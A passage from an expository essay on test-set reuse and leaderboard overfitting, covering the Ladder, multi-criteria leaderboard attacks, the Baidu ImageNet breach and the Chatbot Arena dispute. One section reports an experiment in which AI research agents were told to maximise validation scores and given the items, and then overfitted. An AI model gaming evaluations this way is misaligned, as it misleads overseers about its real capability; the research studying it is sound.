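Blum and Hardt proved that with a margin of about this size, the published record very probably stays within a similar distance of the best true accuracy among the team's submissions so far. The bound depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm, so a team can submit thousands of times. But high precision requires many test items. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, puts the requirement at 1,000 items for a precision of 10 points and a million for a precision of 1 point. Fewer items may be enough, because Blum and Hardt could prove only that an error of about √(log *k* / *n*) is unavoidable, even when a team fixes all its submissions in advance.

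The Ladder avoids the limit of roughly *n*² adaptive questions by leaving most questions unanswered. Its guarantee covers only the best result so far. A developer whose model fails to set a record can't tell whether it fell short by one point or thirty, and a real improvement smaller than the required margin may not show. This may be acceptable for a public ranking, but a team trying to find out which of its ideas work would learn very little from it.

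Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, publishing a score when the gain over the record holder exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. In a majority-vote attack on 4,000 hidden labels, Kaggle's ordinary method reported strongly inflated scores, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from the luckiest of *k* random guesses. They also reran a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. A few places in the top ten changed, but no change was statistically significant. Because that contest had little overfitting, the rerun shows that the Ladder did little damage to an honest ranking, but it is weak evidence of how well the Ladder protects against overfitting.

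Zheng then broke the self-adjusting version. The attacker submits a list of answers that is half ones and half zeros, and each later submission swaps a one with a zero. A lucky swap corrects two answers. The margin depends on how much two submissions differ, and for two lists this similar it is only about 1.4 answers, so the attacker sees every lucky swap and keeps it. A fixed margin prevents this attack. Zheng's simpler method shows each team its best score so far, rounded to a fixed precision.

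### Many ways to be best

Blum and Hardt suggested that ordinary researchers may be protected because they behave like the Ladder, reacting only to results that clearly beat the previous best. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows how much this protection depends on everyone agreeing on what "best" means.

Suppose a benchmark has a mathematics part and a law part. Model A scores 90% and 10%, model B scores 60% on both, and model C scores 10% and 90%. B beats A when both parts count equally, and C beats both when only law counts. Each new model therefore clearly beats the earlier ones under some weighting, although A and C have the same average. On a single scale, the record can rise by a given margin only a limited number of times. Allouah and Duchi define frontier capacity as the length of the longest sequence of score profiles in which each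 new profile beats all earlier ones by a set margin under some allowed weighting. If users may weight the criteria however they like, frontier capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

They then ask how many hidden items an organiser needs to report the best score so far, under whatever weighting a user requests. Let *n*\* be the smallest number that works for every benchmark with *d* criteria and *k* adaptive submissions, at a fixed small error and failure probability. Then

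*n*\* = Θ_*d*(log *k*) for any fixed *d*

*n*\* = Θ(√*k*) when *d* ≥ *C* log *k*

Here Θ means "grows in proportion to, up to constant factors", the subscript indicates that those factors may depend on *d*, and *C* is a constant. With a fixed number of criteria, going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles the log *k* term. Once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of log *k*, the same increase requires about 32 times as many items. Answering arbitrary adaptive questions requires just as many, so tracking only the best no longer has an advantage. Between the two regimes, the number of items required rises exponentially with *d*.

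The proof shows how an analyst can use a leaderboard to answer any question about the hidden data. The analyst prepares a long sequence of profiles, each of which is certain to win under its own weighting. Before submitting each profile, the analyst changes it slightly, by an amount that depends on the answer to the question. Because that submission is now the best under the requested weighting, an accurate leaderboard has to report its score, and the analyst can work out the answer from the score. With enough profiles the analyst can do this at every round. A version of the argument works even when the organiser publishes only the name of a nearly best model.

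Restricting the comparisons restores much of the protection. If users may view only one criterion at a time and can't combine them, frontier capacity grows linearly with *d*, and the √*k* penalty appears only when there are about as many criteria as submissions. Allouah and Duchi also designed a Frontier Ladder, which keeps a new profile only if it beats the retained ones by a margin under some allowed weighting. It adds noise to both the comparison and the profile. The Frontier Ladder comes close to the theoretical minimum at fixed accuracy, but that minimum is large when there are many criteria.

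The researchers tested whether the danger is real at ordinary sizes by attacking archived results from four language model benchmarks. The attacker chose two models with complementary strengths and built thousands of "routers", programs that pick at random which of the two models answers each question. Scoring each router took almost no computation because the archive already held both models' scores on every item. The attacker then used the feedback to combine the promising routers into a final one by majority vote. The researchers measured its real performance on separate items that had given no feedback.

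The attack ran under two kinds of feedback. In one, the attacker saw a router's total score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's score on every task unless some earlier entry was at least as good on all tasks and better on one. The attacker could make 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the other benchmarks. The gap in the table is the largest difference during a run between the best published total and the best total on the separate items, reported as the 90th percentile over 250 runs. A false winner is a final router that ranked first on the reused items but not on the separate ones.

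| Benchmark | Gap, total only | Gap, task scores | False winners, total only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61.2% | 100% |

No final router ranked first on the separate items in any run. Publishing task scores made the problem worse on all four benchmarks, but on three of them, publishing only record totals (middle columns) still let the attacker take a false first place in more than half the runs. These interfaces announced any record, however narrow. When Allouah and Duchi required a margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell to 8.4% with totals and to 66.8% with task scores. Larger margins reduced it further but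 began to hide real improvements.

The attacker makes 32,768 submissions, which a typical developer would not do, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary work runs into this problem. They do show that good experience with single-score leaderboards is weak evidence about benchmarks that publish a score for every task, as many language model benchmarks now do. A low cap on submissions would block this attack if the organiser could enforce it.

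### The ImageNet breach

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was the basis of the best-known contest in image recognition. The contest's organisers kept the test labels hidden on a server and allowed two submissions a week. On 19 May 2015, they announced that one group had got round the limit by creating several accounts (ImageNet, 2015). On 2 June, they identified the group as a team at the Chinese company Baidu (ImageNet, 2015). The team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit allowed about 48. It made more than 40 of those submissions within five days in March.

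The organisers explained that extra submissions let teams pick whichever of many nearly identical models happens to score best, which gives a "small but potentially significant advantage", and choose their next line of research by looking at the test data. They told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and asked it to stay out of the contest for 12 months because anything it built on those results would keep the advantage.

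Ren Wu, who signed the team's apology, also offered a defence. dswalter's *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* quotes it. The rule said "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week", and Wu read "you" as one person. His paper had five authors, so on that reading they could have made ten submissions a week, or more than 200 over the whole period. Forty submissions in five days would still have broken the rule. Baidu also rejected the defence. According to the South China Morning Post, the company found that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, and it dismissed a member of the team.

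The episode shows that a cap's strength depends heavily on its wording and enforcement as well as its mathematics. The numerical limit was clear, but it was unclear whom the rule applied to, and the server could not detect that 30 accounts belonged to one team. The organisers noticed only after more than five months. They could reconstruct what had happened because the server had recorded every submission.

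### Error spending in clinical trials

Medical researchers have a more developed way of limiting how often they check data. Suppose a trial compares a useless drug with a placebo, and a single test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. If the researchers test the accumulating results five times at that same 5% level and stop at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. With ten tests, it is about 19%.

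The remedy is to set a stricter threshold at each look so that the total chance of a false positive stays at 5%. Dividing the 5% equally among five looks would give each a threshold of 1%, which is stricter than necessary because the looks share much of the same data and so tend to produce the same errors. In the design named after Stuart Pocock, a threshold of about 1.6% at each of five equally spaced looks keeps the total at 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming design requires very strong evidence at the early looks and can therefore use a threshold of about 4.1% at the last. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets made the method more flexible with a spending function, which sets in advance how much of the 5% may be used by the time any given fraction of the data has arrived. Researchers can then add or move a look, as long as the interim results don't influence its timing.

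Organisers of AI tests could copy two features of this system. First, it limits the total risk of error, and the number of looks at the data follows from that limit. A rule such as "two submissions a week" does not specify how much error is allowed. Second, trials restrict who sees the results. An independent committee usually examines the interim data and tells the investigators only whether to continue, so they learn very little from each look.

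The thresholds used in clinical trials don't carry over to benchmarks. A trial tests one hypothesis, fixed before the first patient enrols, and the interim results affect only when it stops. A developer who sees a benchmark score changes the model and tests the new version. The error allowance then has to cover every model the developer might have built. The counting argument does this, but it makes the threshold for each model much stricter.

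### The Chatbot Arena dispute

Users of Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. Leaving out ties, voters prefer a model that leads another by 100 points about 64% of the time, and one that leads by 11 points 51.6% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused the operators of Chatbot Arena of letting a few large companies test many private variants and publish only the best. To find these variants, they collected 5,864 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They identified 27 private models from Meta, all tested in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google, but none from a university. Including the separate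 image leaderboard, Meta had 43. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants then released one model publicly, which ranked second.

The main dispute became how much such testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated a provider whose variants scatter around 1,200 points. The text of their paper reports a gain of about 50 points from choosing the best of 20 variants, but a summary box reports about 100 points from choosing the best of 10. They also ran a small experiment on the real site, where two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

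LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depended entirely on the spread among the simulated variants, which was chosen arbitrarily. In LMArena's own simulation, based on Arena data, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it faded as new users voted. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes two reasons why the best of many variants scores well. The variant may be lucky, which is a bias, or it may really be better, and helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

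The operators make the better case about how much luck inflates the top score. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of a score is about 6 points. The top score among 50 equally good variants would on average be 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points, close to the operators' figure. Singh and colleagues' simulation includes real differences between variants, so luck can't account for all of its 50 points. The gap between the two identical copies is also ordinary noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

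But ordinary noise is enough to cause the winner's curse. LMArena is right that the identical copies' intervals overlap, but that doesn't answer the complaint that a company allowed to discard the lower score comes out ahead. The bias also depends heavily on the number of votes. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points, and the luckiest of 50 equally good variants would score about 25 points too high. New votes reduce this excess, but only gradually if the site pools them with the old ones. After 3,000 votes in private testing and 2,000 after release, an initial excess of 11 points would shrink to about 7. Scoring the released model only on votes cast after its release would remove the excess at once.

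New votes can't remove an advantage that comes from fitting the voters' tastes. In April 2025 the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison 2025). Such a model really does win more votes, but whether it is better for other purposes is a question of construct validity. A company with 27 attempts has more chances to find a variant that suits these voters.

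Private testing gives a company users' questions as well as scores. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions they received in December 2024 came up again word for word in January. When they raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 questions drawn from the site. Its score on a general knowledge test did not improve. LMArena points out that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't measure how many points a company would gain on the live ranking. It does suggest that training on the questions helps a model do well on similar ones.

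The two sides also disagreed about whether the policy was secret. The general rule that companies could test unreleased models under anonymous names was public by April 2024, when Willison (2024) quoted it. The passage he quoted does not mention testing many variants at once, and LMArena promised in its reply to mention this explicitly in a future version. LMArena also said that every provider could use the scheme, and that Cohere, where several of the critics worked, had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. Equal permission is fair to the competitors if they all know about it, but it doesn't make a selected score any less biased for people who read the ranking.

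### What changed afterwards

Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to set a stated limit on how many private variants each company could test at a time, such as three. The operators instead promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, on 18 September 2025 they introduced a label that marks the score of any publicly released model that its maker had tested anonymously as "preliminary" until "enough" new votes come in. This rule covers more models than the promised one but doesn't specify the number of votes.

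Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows companies to test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints". Arena shares the results privately with the company, which may withdraw a model during testing. Once a public model enters testing, nobody can stop the process, and Arena publishes the score. For early releases, the company must confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will publish. Arena's later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. Neither version specifies how many variants a company may test or requires anyone to publish them all.

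The label addresses the part of the problem that new votes can correct. Readers still don't know how many pre-release tests lie behind a score. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 such tests, compared with just over 400 public models.

### A register of all attempts

Readers need to know how many models were tried before they can interpret the best score. A published score could belong to the luckiest of 25 models or to a single model measured once. A reader who knows there were 25 attempts can allow for the winner's curse, and one who also has the other 24 scores can estimate how much the models really differ.

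For this to work, the organiser has to enter each attempt in the register before anyone knows its result, and keep it there even if the developer withdraws. Otherwise disappointing attempts will tend to disappear. Similarly, since 2005 leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first patient if they want to publish it, so that outsiders can see which trials never reported a result. A register for AI tests would also need to show what each answer revealed, because ten exact scores can reveal as much as a hundred pass-or-fail results.

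The register's usefulness depends on how well it identifies the people behind the attempts. Zheng extended the Ladder's guarantee to a participant with *M* accounts and found that the error bound grows to about (*M* log *k* / *n*)^(1/3). Ten accounts therefore require ten times as many items for the same precision. A participant who opens a new account for every submission has no earlier score to beat and sees every score, as on an ordinary leaderboard.

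Hiding the scores and showing only exact ranks does not help. In another of Zheng's attacks, the attacker uses two accounts, A and B. The attacker copies A's answers, changes one, and submits the new list from B. If B moves above A, the attacker changes another answer in that list and submits it from A. Each time one account overtakes the other, the attacker learns that the last change was right. By continuing to alternate between accounts, the attacker can eventually reach a perfect score.

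An organiser can respond by verifying identities and applying the cap to a whole company, including its subsidiaries and contractors. Blum and Hardt suggest an alternative that needs no identity checks. The organiser attaches a Ladder to each rank on the board instead of each team, and compares every submission with the ranks from the top down, so opening a new account doesn't reset the comparison. The drawback is that honest newcomers learn little until they beat somebody already on the board.

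### Conditions for a useful cap

The organiser has to set a total budget before the first submission, and can calculate it with the counting formula. With a tolerance of 10 points and 95% confidence, the budget is 23 yes-or-no answers or two exact scores on 1,000 items, and 283 yes-or-no answers or 21 exact scores on 10,000 items. A weekly limit alone does not bound the total, so a test that uses one also needs a closing date or new items. At two exact scores a week, a developer testing on 1,000 items would reach the 19-point bound in five weeks.

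The query budget must count every test result that can influence a model, including results given to other people. When a leaderboard is public, each team learns from its rivals' scores as well as its own, so a separate allowance for each team understates the total. A company with its own copy of the test could also run a million private trials and use its two official submissions to confirm the best one.

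An organiser that relies on publishing only records must decide in advance the margin for a new record and how to combine criteria, and must avoid publishing scores for individual tasks. Many users will dislike this, since they often need the task scores to choose a model. Someone must also be willing to enforce the rules against important participants. ImageNet's organisers did this with Baidu, but organisers who depend on companies for early access to their models have a reason to be lenient.

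Even when everyone obeys a cap, the winning score still includes some luck. Kaggle therefore splits its hidden items into two sets. In the photo quality contest, teams saw scores based on 3,600 items during the competition, and the other 8,400 decided the final ranking after submissions closed.

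## How much harm ordinary reuse of a test set has done

Machine learning researchers have mostly ignored these precautions. Moritz Hardt's article *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, appears in more than 15,000 papers. Anyone can download its test images with the answers. Many developers also tune directly on the items they use to report results. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) cite the official example code of PyTorch, a widely used software library. The code scores a model on ImageNet's validation images throughout training and keeps the best version, although researchers usually publish their results on those same images.

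Researchers who looked for harm from ordinary test-set reuse found little, although the majority-vote attack shows that reuse could in theory have been ruinous.

### Rebuilt test sets and Kaggle contests

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures for collecting and labelling photographs. They ran existing models on the new images, which no developer could have tuned to. Fregonara and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet. The models ranked in almost the same order as before, and their new accuracy was close to a linear function of their old accuracy.

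The pattern of the drops suggests a cause other than overfitting, despite their size. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the longest record of test results to learn from. Instead, the models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and a gain on the old set came with a slightly larger gain on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder, despite the effort to copy the original procedure. The drop therefore can't be read as the adaptivity gap, which concerns new items of exactly the same kind as the old ones.

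Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison because its organisers usually split one pool of hidden items at random. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared two rankings from each of over one hundred Kaggle competitions: the public ranking, which entrants could consult throughout, and the final ranking, based on items used only once. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting. It probably helped that Kaggle limited how often people could submit, and that entrants knew other items would decide the prize, so they had nothing to gain from fitting the public ones. Developers who report scores on a public benchmark usually face no second test on unused items.

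### Breaking the rule on purpose

Rankings can stay the same even when scores are inflated, because tuning could raise every model's score by the same amount. Fregonara and colleagues measured this inflation by training 36,000 models on five small benchmarks, with eight model designs on each. In each of 30 runs per design, they tried 30 random settings and chose the best one first by validation score and then by test score. Choosing by test score instead of validation score raised the average test score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.2 to 2.8 points on the other four benchmarks.

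When the researchers tuned all eight designs on the test set, the ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on the other two a single pair of nearly equal designs swapped places. When they instead tuned one design on the test set and its rivals on validation data, that design overtook at least one rival in 18 of 40 cases.

The inflation on CIFAR-10 is far too small to account for the drops on the rebuilt test set, which supports Recht and colleagues' explanation. However, random search is a mild form of reuse because its settings do not depend on earlier scores. The experiment therefore measured the luck of picking the best of 30, and Fregonara and colleagues say a search that learns from its results could overfit more.

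### Why the damage was small

Blum and Hardt suggested one explanation, that developers react only to clear improvements, so years of test results have passed very little information into the models. Tijana Zrnic and Hardt (2019) reached a related result for what they call natural analysts, who give most weight to recent results or stay close to their starting point. These analysts adapt, though much less than the attacker in the worst-case theory. But current practice fits Blum and Hardt's explanation poorly, because people also pay attention to unclear improvements. More than half of the 2025 records on SWE-bench Verified were gains smaller than Xu and colleagues' estimate of how much luck had raised the leaders' scores.

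Another explanation is that competing models make similar errors. Horia Mania and colleagues (2019) found that models in ordinary use agree far more often than their accuracies alone would imply, and proved that a test set can be reused more when models are similar in this way. As with the winner's curse, only the questions on which two models differ can affect which one is ahead. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of a 500-question test. If their errors are independent, exactly one of them is right on 42% of the questions, and the standard error of the difference between their scores is 2.9 points. If exactly one is right on only 5% of the questions, the standard error is 1 point.

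Vitaly Feldman and colleagues (2019) also showed that attacks on a test set are less effective when its questions have more possible answers. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one on a yes-or-no question, but leaves 999 candidates on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. This can't explain why tests with only two possible answers have remained reliable.

The most ambitious explanation comes from Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang (2021). They consider how briefly a successful model could be described to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. A description of *b* bits can refer to at most 2^*b* models, so the counting argument for query budgets applies with *b* in place of the number of yes-or-no answers. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, a 100-bit description would limit the error in the model's measured accuracy to 2.7 points, with 95% confidence.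 This limit holds no matter how many experiments led to the model.

### A compression test on research agents

This idea is hard to test on people because they can't forget what they have seen. An AI agent can start again with an empty memory, so Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) ran the experiment with agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. All the agents were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

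1. An explorer agent trained models, submitted them for scoring on hidden validation items, and used the scores to decide what to try next, for up to several hundred rounds.
2. A compressor agent read the record of the search and summed up the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. A reproducer agent received only this summary and the training data, and built a model from them.

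Across eight datasets, covering tasks from census records to image generation, the explorers set 41 new records. Reproducers given 32-token summaries came within 5% of the explorer's result, or beat it, on 38 of them. With an empty summary, they reached only the level of the explorer's first attempt, so the 32 tokens did carry the improvement. A summary that short should have lost any advantage that came from quirks of the validation items. The explorers' validation scores also stayed close to their scores on a separate holdout.

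Bertran and colleagues then ran the explorers again with much less feedback, telling them only whether each model had set a new record. On all eight datasets, these explorers did as well on the holdout as those that saw full scores, or slightly better. This is good evidence that an agent can work from clear wins and losses alone. Limiting the feedback also guaranteed a bound on the error. With at most 50 submissions and seven records, the bound was between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification tasks, and the observed gaps were at most 1.9 points.

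The team also tried to make the agents overfit. They told the agents to maximise the validation score above all else, gave them the validation items, and on several tasks used fewer items or added wrong labels. The validation result was then more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. In all 38 cases, reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer, compared with only 6 of the other 64. So the compression test can detect overfitting as well as confirm its absence, at least when the overfitting is this crude.

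The formal guarantee for the summaries is much weaker than these results. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token summary and 5,000 validation items, the counting bound is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, since most strings of tokens are not sensible strategies. The bound also covers only the reproducer's model.

Arora and Zhang also require a referee that has learned nothing from the test set, but a language model was trained on a large literature about which methods score well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A few tokens can be enough for it to reproduce a recipe that other people found by tuning on those images. Bertran and colleagues discuss the risk that the agent memorised validation data, and suggest using datasets collected after its training. Their CIFAR-10 holdout came from the same public collection as the validation images, so comparing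 the two would not reveal overfitting already present in the field's common knowledge.

### From past reuse to present reuse

People often infer from the historical studies that reusing a test set is mostly safe today. Written out, the inference has three premises:

1. Heavy reuse of earlier test sets did little harm.
2. It did little harm because developers learned little from each score, their models made similar errors, and their successful ideas were simple.
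3. Developers now work in much the same way, on tests that are about as robust.

The historical claim holds for image classification and for Kaggle, but those are favourable cases. At the same accuracy, sampling noise is ten times smaller on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images than on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Fregonara and colleagues also cite exceptions. Koleiev and colleagues (2026) deliberately tuned one model to the test data of several drug-property benchmarks and got it into the top ranks. Liao and colleagues (2021) suggest that overfitting may be worse when models predict quantities instead of categories.

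The causes of this protection are less certain than the protection itself. There is evidence for both similar errors and short descriptions, but nobody has measured how much each contributed, so it is hard to say how much protection would remain without one of them.

Automated search is the obvious change in how developers work, and the evidence on whether it leads to overfitting is mixed. Bertran and colleagues' agents did not overfit in several hundred rounds when they saw only scores. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that enters Kaggle-style competitions. Earlier work on such agents had found that picking the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. That figure overstates the problem, because picking by test score also favours entries that were lucky on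 the test. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fixed the data splits, hid the scoring labels from the agent, and chose the final entry on labels that the search had never used. Performance then kept improving between 24 and 72 hours of search, and they concluded that the earlier "overfitting" came from noisy evaluation rather than memorised data.

This is encouraging, but their agent had protections that many automated searches lack. A search can quickly find any gaps in the scoring rule, as Gallego's programs for graphics chips did. These experiments also ran for only hundreds of rounds, far fewer than a company could run.

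Richer feedback is a more serious problem for the inference, because Allouah and Duchi's result undermines the argument from clear improvements when a leaderboard has many criteria. Access to the test items is worse still. Bertran and colleagues' explorers overfitted when they had that access and were told to win at all costs, though the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Commercial stakes matter partly because they make access unequal. Fregonara and colleagues found that tuning barely changes a ranking when competitors tune equally, but often changes it when only one does. On Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues estimated that the two providers given the most data had received 19.2% and 20.4% of the site's total. Entrants to the older contests had roughly equal chances to learn from the public scores, apart from cases such as Baidu's. Higher stakes also give developers a reason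 to pursue gains that researchers might once have ignored.

Past experience with test reuse is therefore a fair guide for a developer who submits models to a large hidden test and sees one score per model, even if an agent does the work, but it is a poor guide for small tests, leaderboards that publish many scores per model, and rankings on which some companies have had much more practice than others.

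### Hardt's view

Hardt helped design the reusable holdout and the Ladder, and he was also an author of the Kaggle study. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

In the article introducing his 2025 book of the same title, he argues that benchmarks produced reliable rankings, but that scores did not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets were similar. The most striking evidence is ImageNot, a dataset that researchers made from noisy web images to be as different from ImageNet as possible, apart from its size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

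Hardt doubts that language model rankings are as dependable. Nobody outside the developer knows what data a model was trained on, so a weaker model may rank higher because it was trained more on the task. He proposes training every model on the same task data just before the test. In benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a weak model to the ranking can also change the order of the top models. As models become better than the people who grade them, organisers turn to other models as judges. Hardt reports that when the judge is no better than the model it grades, even the best statistical correction for the judge's bias helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

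Hardt can consistently think that reusing test sets did little harm and that current benchmarks are in a bad state, because none of these problems is overfitting through repeated scoring.

### Noise at the top of a ranking

The wrong model can also rank first when nobody has tuned anything. Suppose one model has a true accuracy of 71%, ten rivals have 70%, and all are tested on the same 500 questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the chance variation specific to each model's score has a standard deviation of about 1 point. The best model would beat any given rival about three times in four, but it would rank first only about a third of the time.

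*The Leaderboard Lottery*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, found this problem in simulations based on data from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Across repeated samples of questions, the reported winner was truly the best model only 0 to 58% of the time. The usual error bars do not help much, because each describes a single model, and calling a model the best requires comparing it with all the others.

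The paper's remedy is to report a confidence set, a list of models that could plausibly be the best. The method resamples the test questions many times, keeping all the models' answers to each question together. It uses the resamples to calculate how far the best model might fall behind the leader through bad luck, adjusting for the number of models. The list includes every model within that distance of the leader. In the simulations, the list contained the truly best model at least 95% of the time, but it was often long, with 8 to 35 models.

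Xu and colleagues found a similar result on SWE-bench Verified. When they resampled its tasks, the two tied leaders came first only 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-place model came first 26.4% of the time. Their method puts 13 of the 173 entries in the leading group.

Rankings by votes can be fragile too. Huang, Shen and colleagues found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings* that removing 0.003% of the votes (3 in every 100,000) can be enough to change the leader. They searched for the most influential votes, so random losses of that size would rarely change it. Neuhof and Benjamini show in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that rankings on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many fields, also differ substantially from one subject to another. Adding more questions in the same proportions would not settle which subjects should count.

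A confidence set accounts for chance in which questions were drawn but not for tuning to those questions, so a model that has overfitted them can cause better models to be excluded from the set.

### Reporting a score after selection

Zhang and colleagues' study of prompt search addresses a different question. It proposes SIREN, a method for deciding what score a developer should report after choosing among many candidates. SIREN begins after the search has ended.

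1. Freeze the shortlist of candidates, and take a pool of test items that the search never used.
2. Divide the pool at random into two halves.
3. Score the candidates on one half, and give higher-scoring candidates more weight.
4. Score them again on the other half, and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat with new random splits (ten in the experiments) and average the results.

The separation in steps 3 and 4 stops a candidate from benefiting twice from the same lucky items. To calculate a margin of error without rerunning the whole search, SIREN gives the test items random weights and estimates how much the result would change, including through changes in which candidates the method favours.

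In the experiments on mathematics and law questions, Zhang and colleagues also tested how often each method correctly showed whether tuning had improved on the default prompt. Reporting the winner's score was right in 109 of 176 comparisons, and SIREN was right in 167. But the reference answers came from SIREN's own weighting rule, which gives SIREN an advantage.

With the setting used in the experiments, that rule gives a prompt that scores 40% only about 11% more weight than one that scores 30%, so SIREN's result is close to a plain average of the shortlist. A developer who will deploy only the best prompt needs to know how well that prompt will score. For one model, Yi-1.5, the best prompt scored 19.6% on the whole pool of mathematics questions. Repeatedly choosing the winner on one half of the pool and scoring it on the other also gave 19.6%, so there was no sign that selection had inflated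 the score. SIREN's estimate was 16.2%, because it gave weight to worse prompts that nobody would have deployed.

Zhang and colleagues spread the weight among candidates because, when two are nearly tied, a few items can flip the choice of a single winner and make the stated margins unreliable. In their simulations, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value as little as 89.8% of the time with a single winner, and 93.7 to 96.0% of the time with spread weights. A developer who intends to deploy one prompt can still choose it on one set of unused items and report its score on another, though this leaves fewer items for each step.

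## Private and rotated test sets

Organisers keep a test's content private, replace it regularly, or do both to guard against its questions and answers appearing in developers' training data. Limiting scores does not address this problem.

### What an organiser can withhold

An organiser can withhold a test's items, answers, scores or general design (the sources of its questions and the proportion drawn from each). Withholding each one blocks a different way to get a misleading score.

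| Withheld | What this blocks | What a developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Training on the questions | Tune to the scores, or practise on similar questions |
| Answers only | Copying the answer key | Write answers to the public questions and train on those |
| Scores, until development ends | Tuning to feedback, and publishing the luckiest of many variants | Train on any items that have leaked |
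| General design | Practising for one particular kind of question | Tune to the scores, or train on leaked items |

ImageNet's organisers withheld only the answers, and Kaggle withholds the deciding scores until submissions close.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter, explains why someone might hide a test's design as well as its questions. A developer who knows that a mathematics test draws heavily on competition problems can train on thousands of similar problems without seeing the test's questions. This is a problem of construct validity, so keeping individual questions secret does not prevent it. A developer who doesn't know the design has to prepare for whatever the test might contain. The chapter proves that the usefulness lost by preparing this way is at most proportional to the distance between what the developer expects and what users need. A secret design therefore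 helps only if developers expect a broad test.

### Tuning through scores alone

The majority-vote attack uses only total scores, so it works just as well when the items are private. The counting argument bounds the damage only if the organiser also limits the answers it gives.

The ARC Prize is a contest in which programs solve puzzles on coloured grids. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. If 10,000 unrelated programs each had a true success rate of 50%, the best would score about 69% on 100 tasks by luck. This inflation would have been smaller among real entries, but it can arise even if nobody sees the tasks.

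Questions can also leak while the test is running. Many companies let outsiders use their models only over the internet, so an organiser has to send the questions to the company being tested. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that the company can log the questions and that the log can end up in later training data. Google DeepMind (2026) has piloted a technical arrangement in which neither side sees the other's material.

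### Test items in training data

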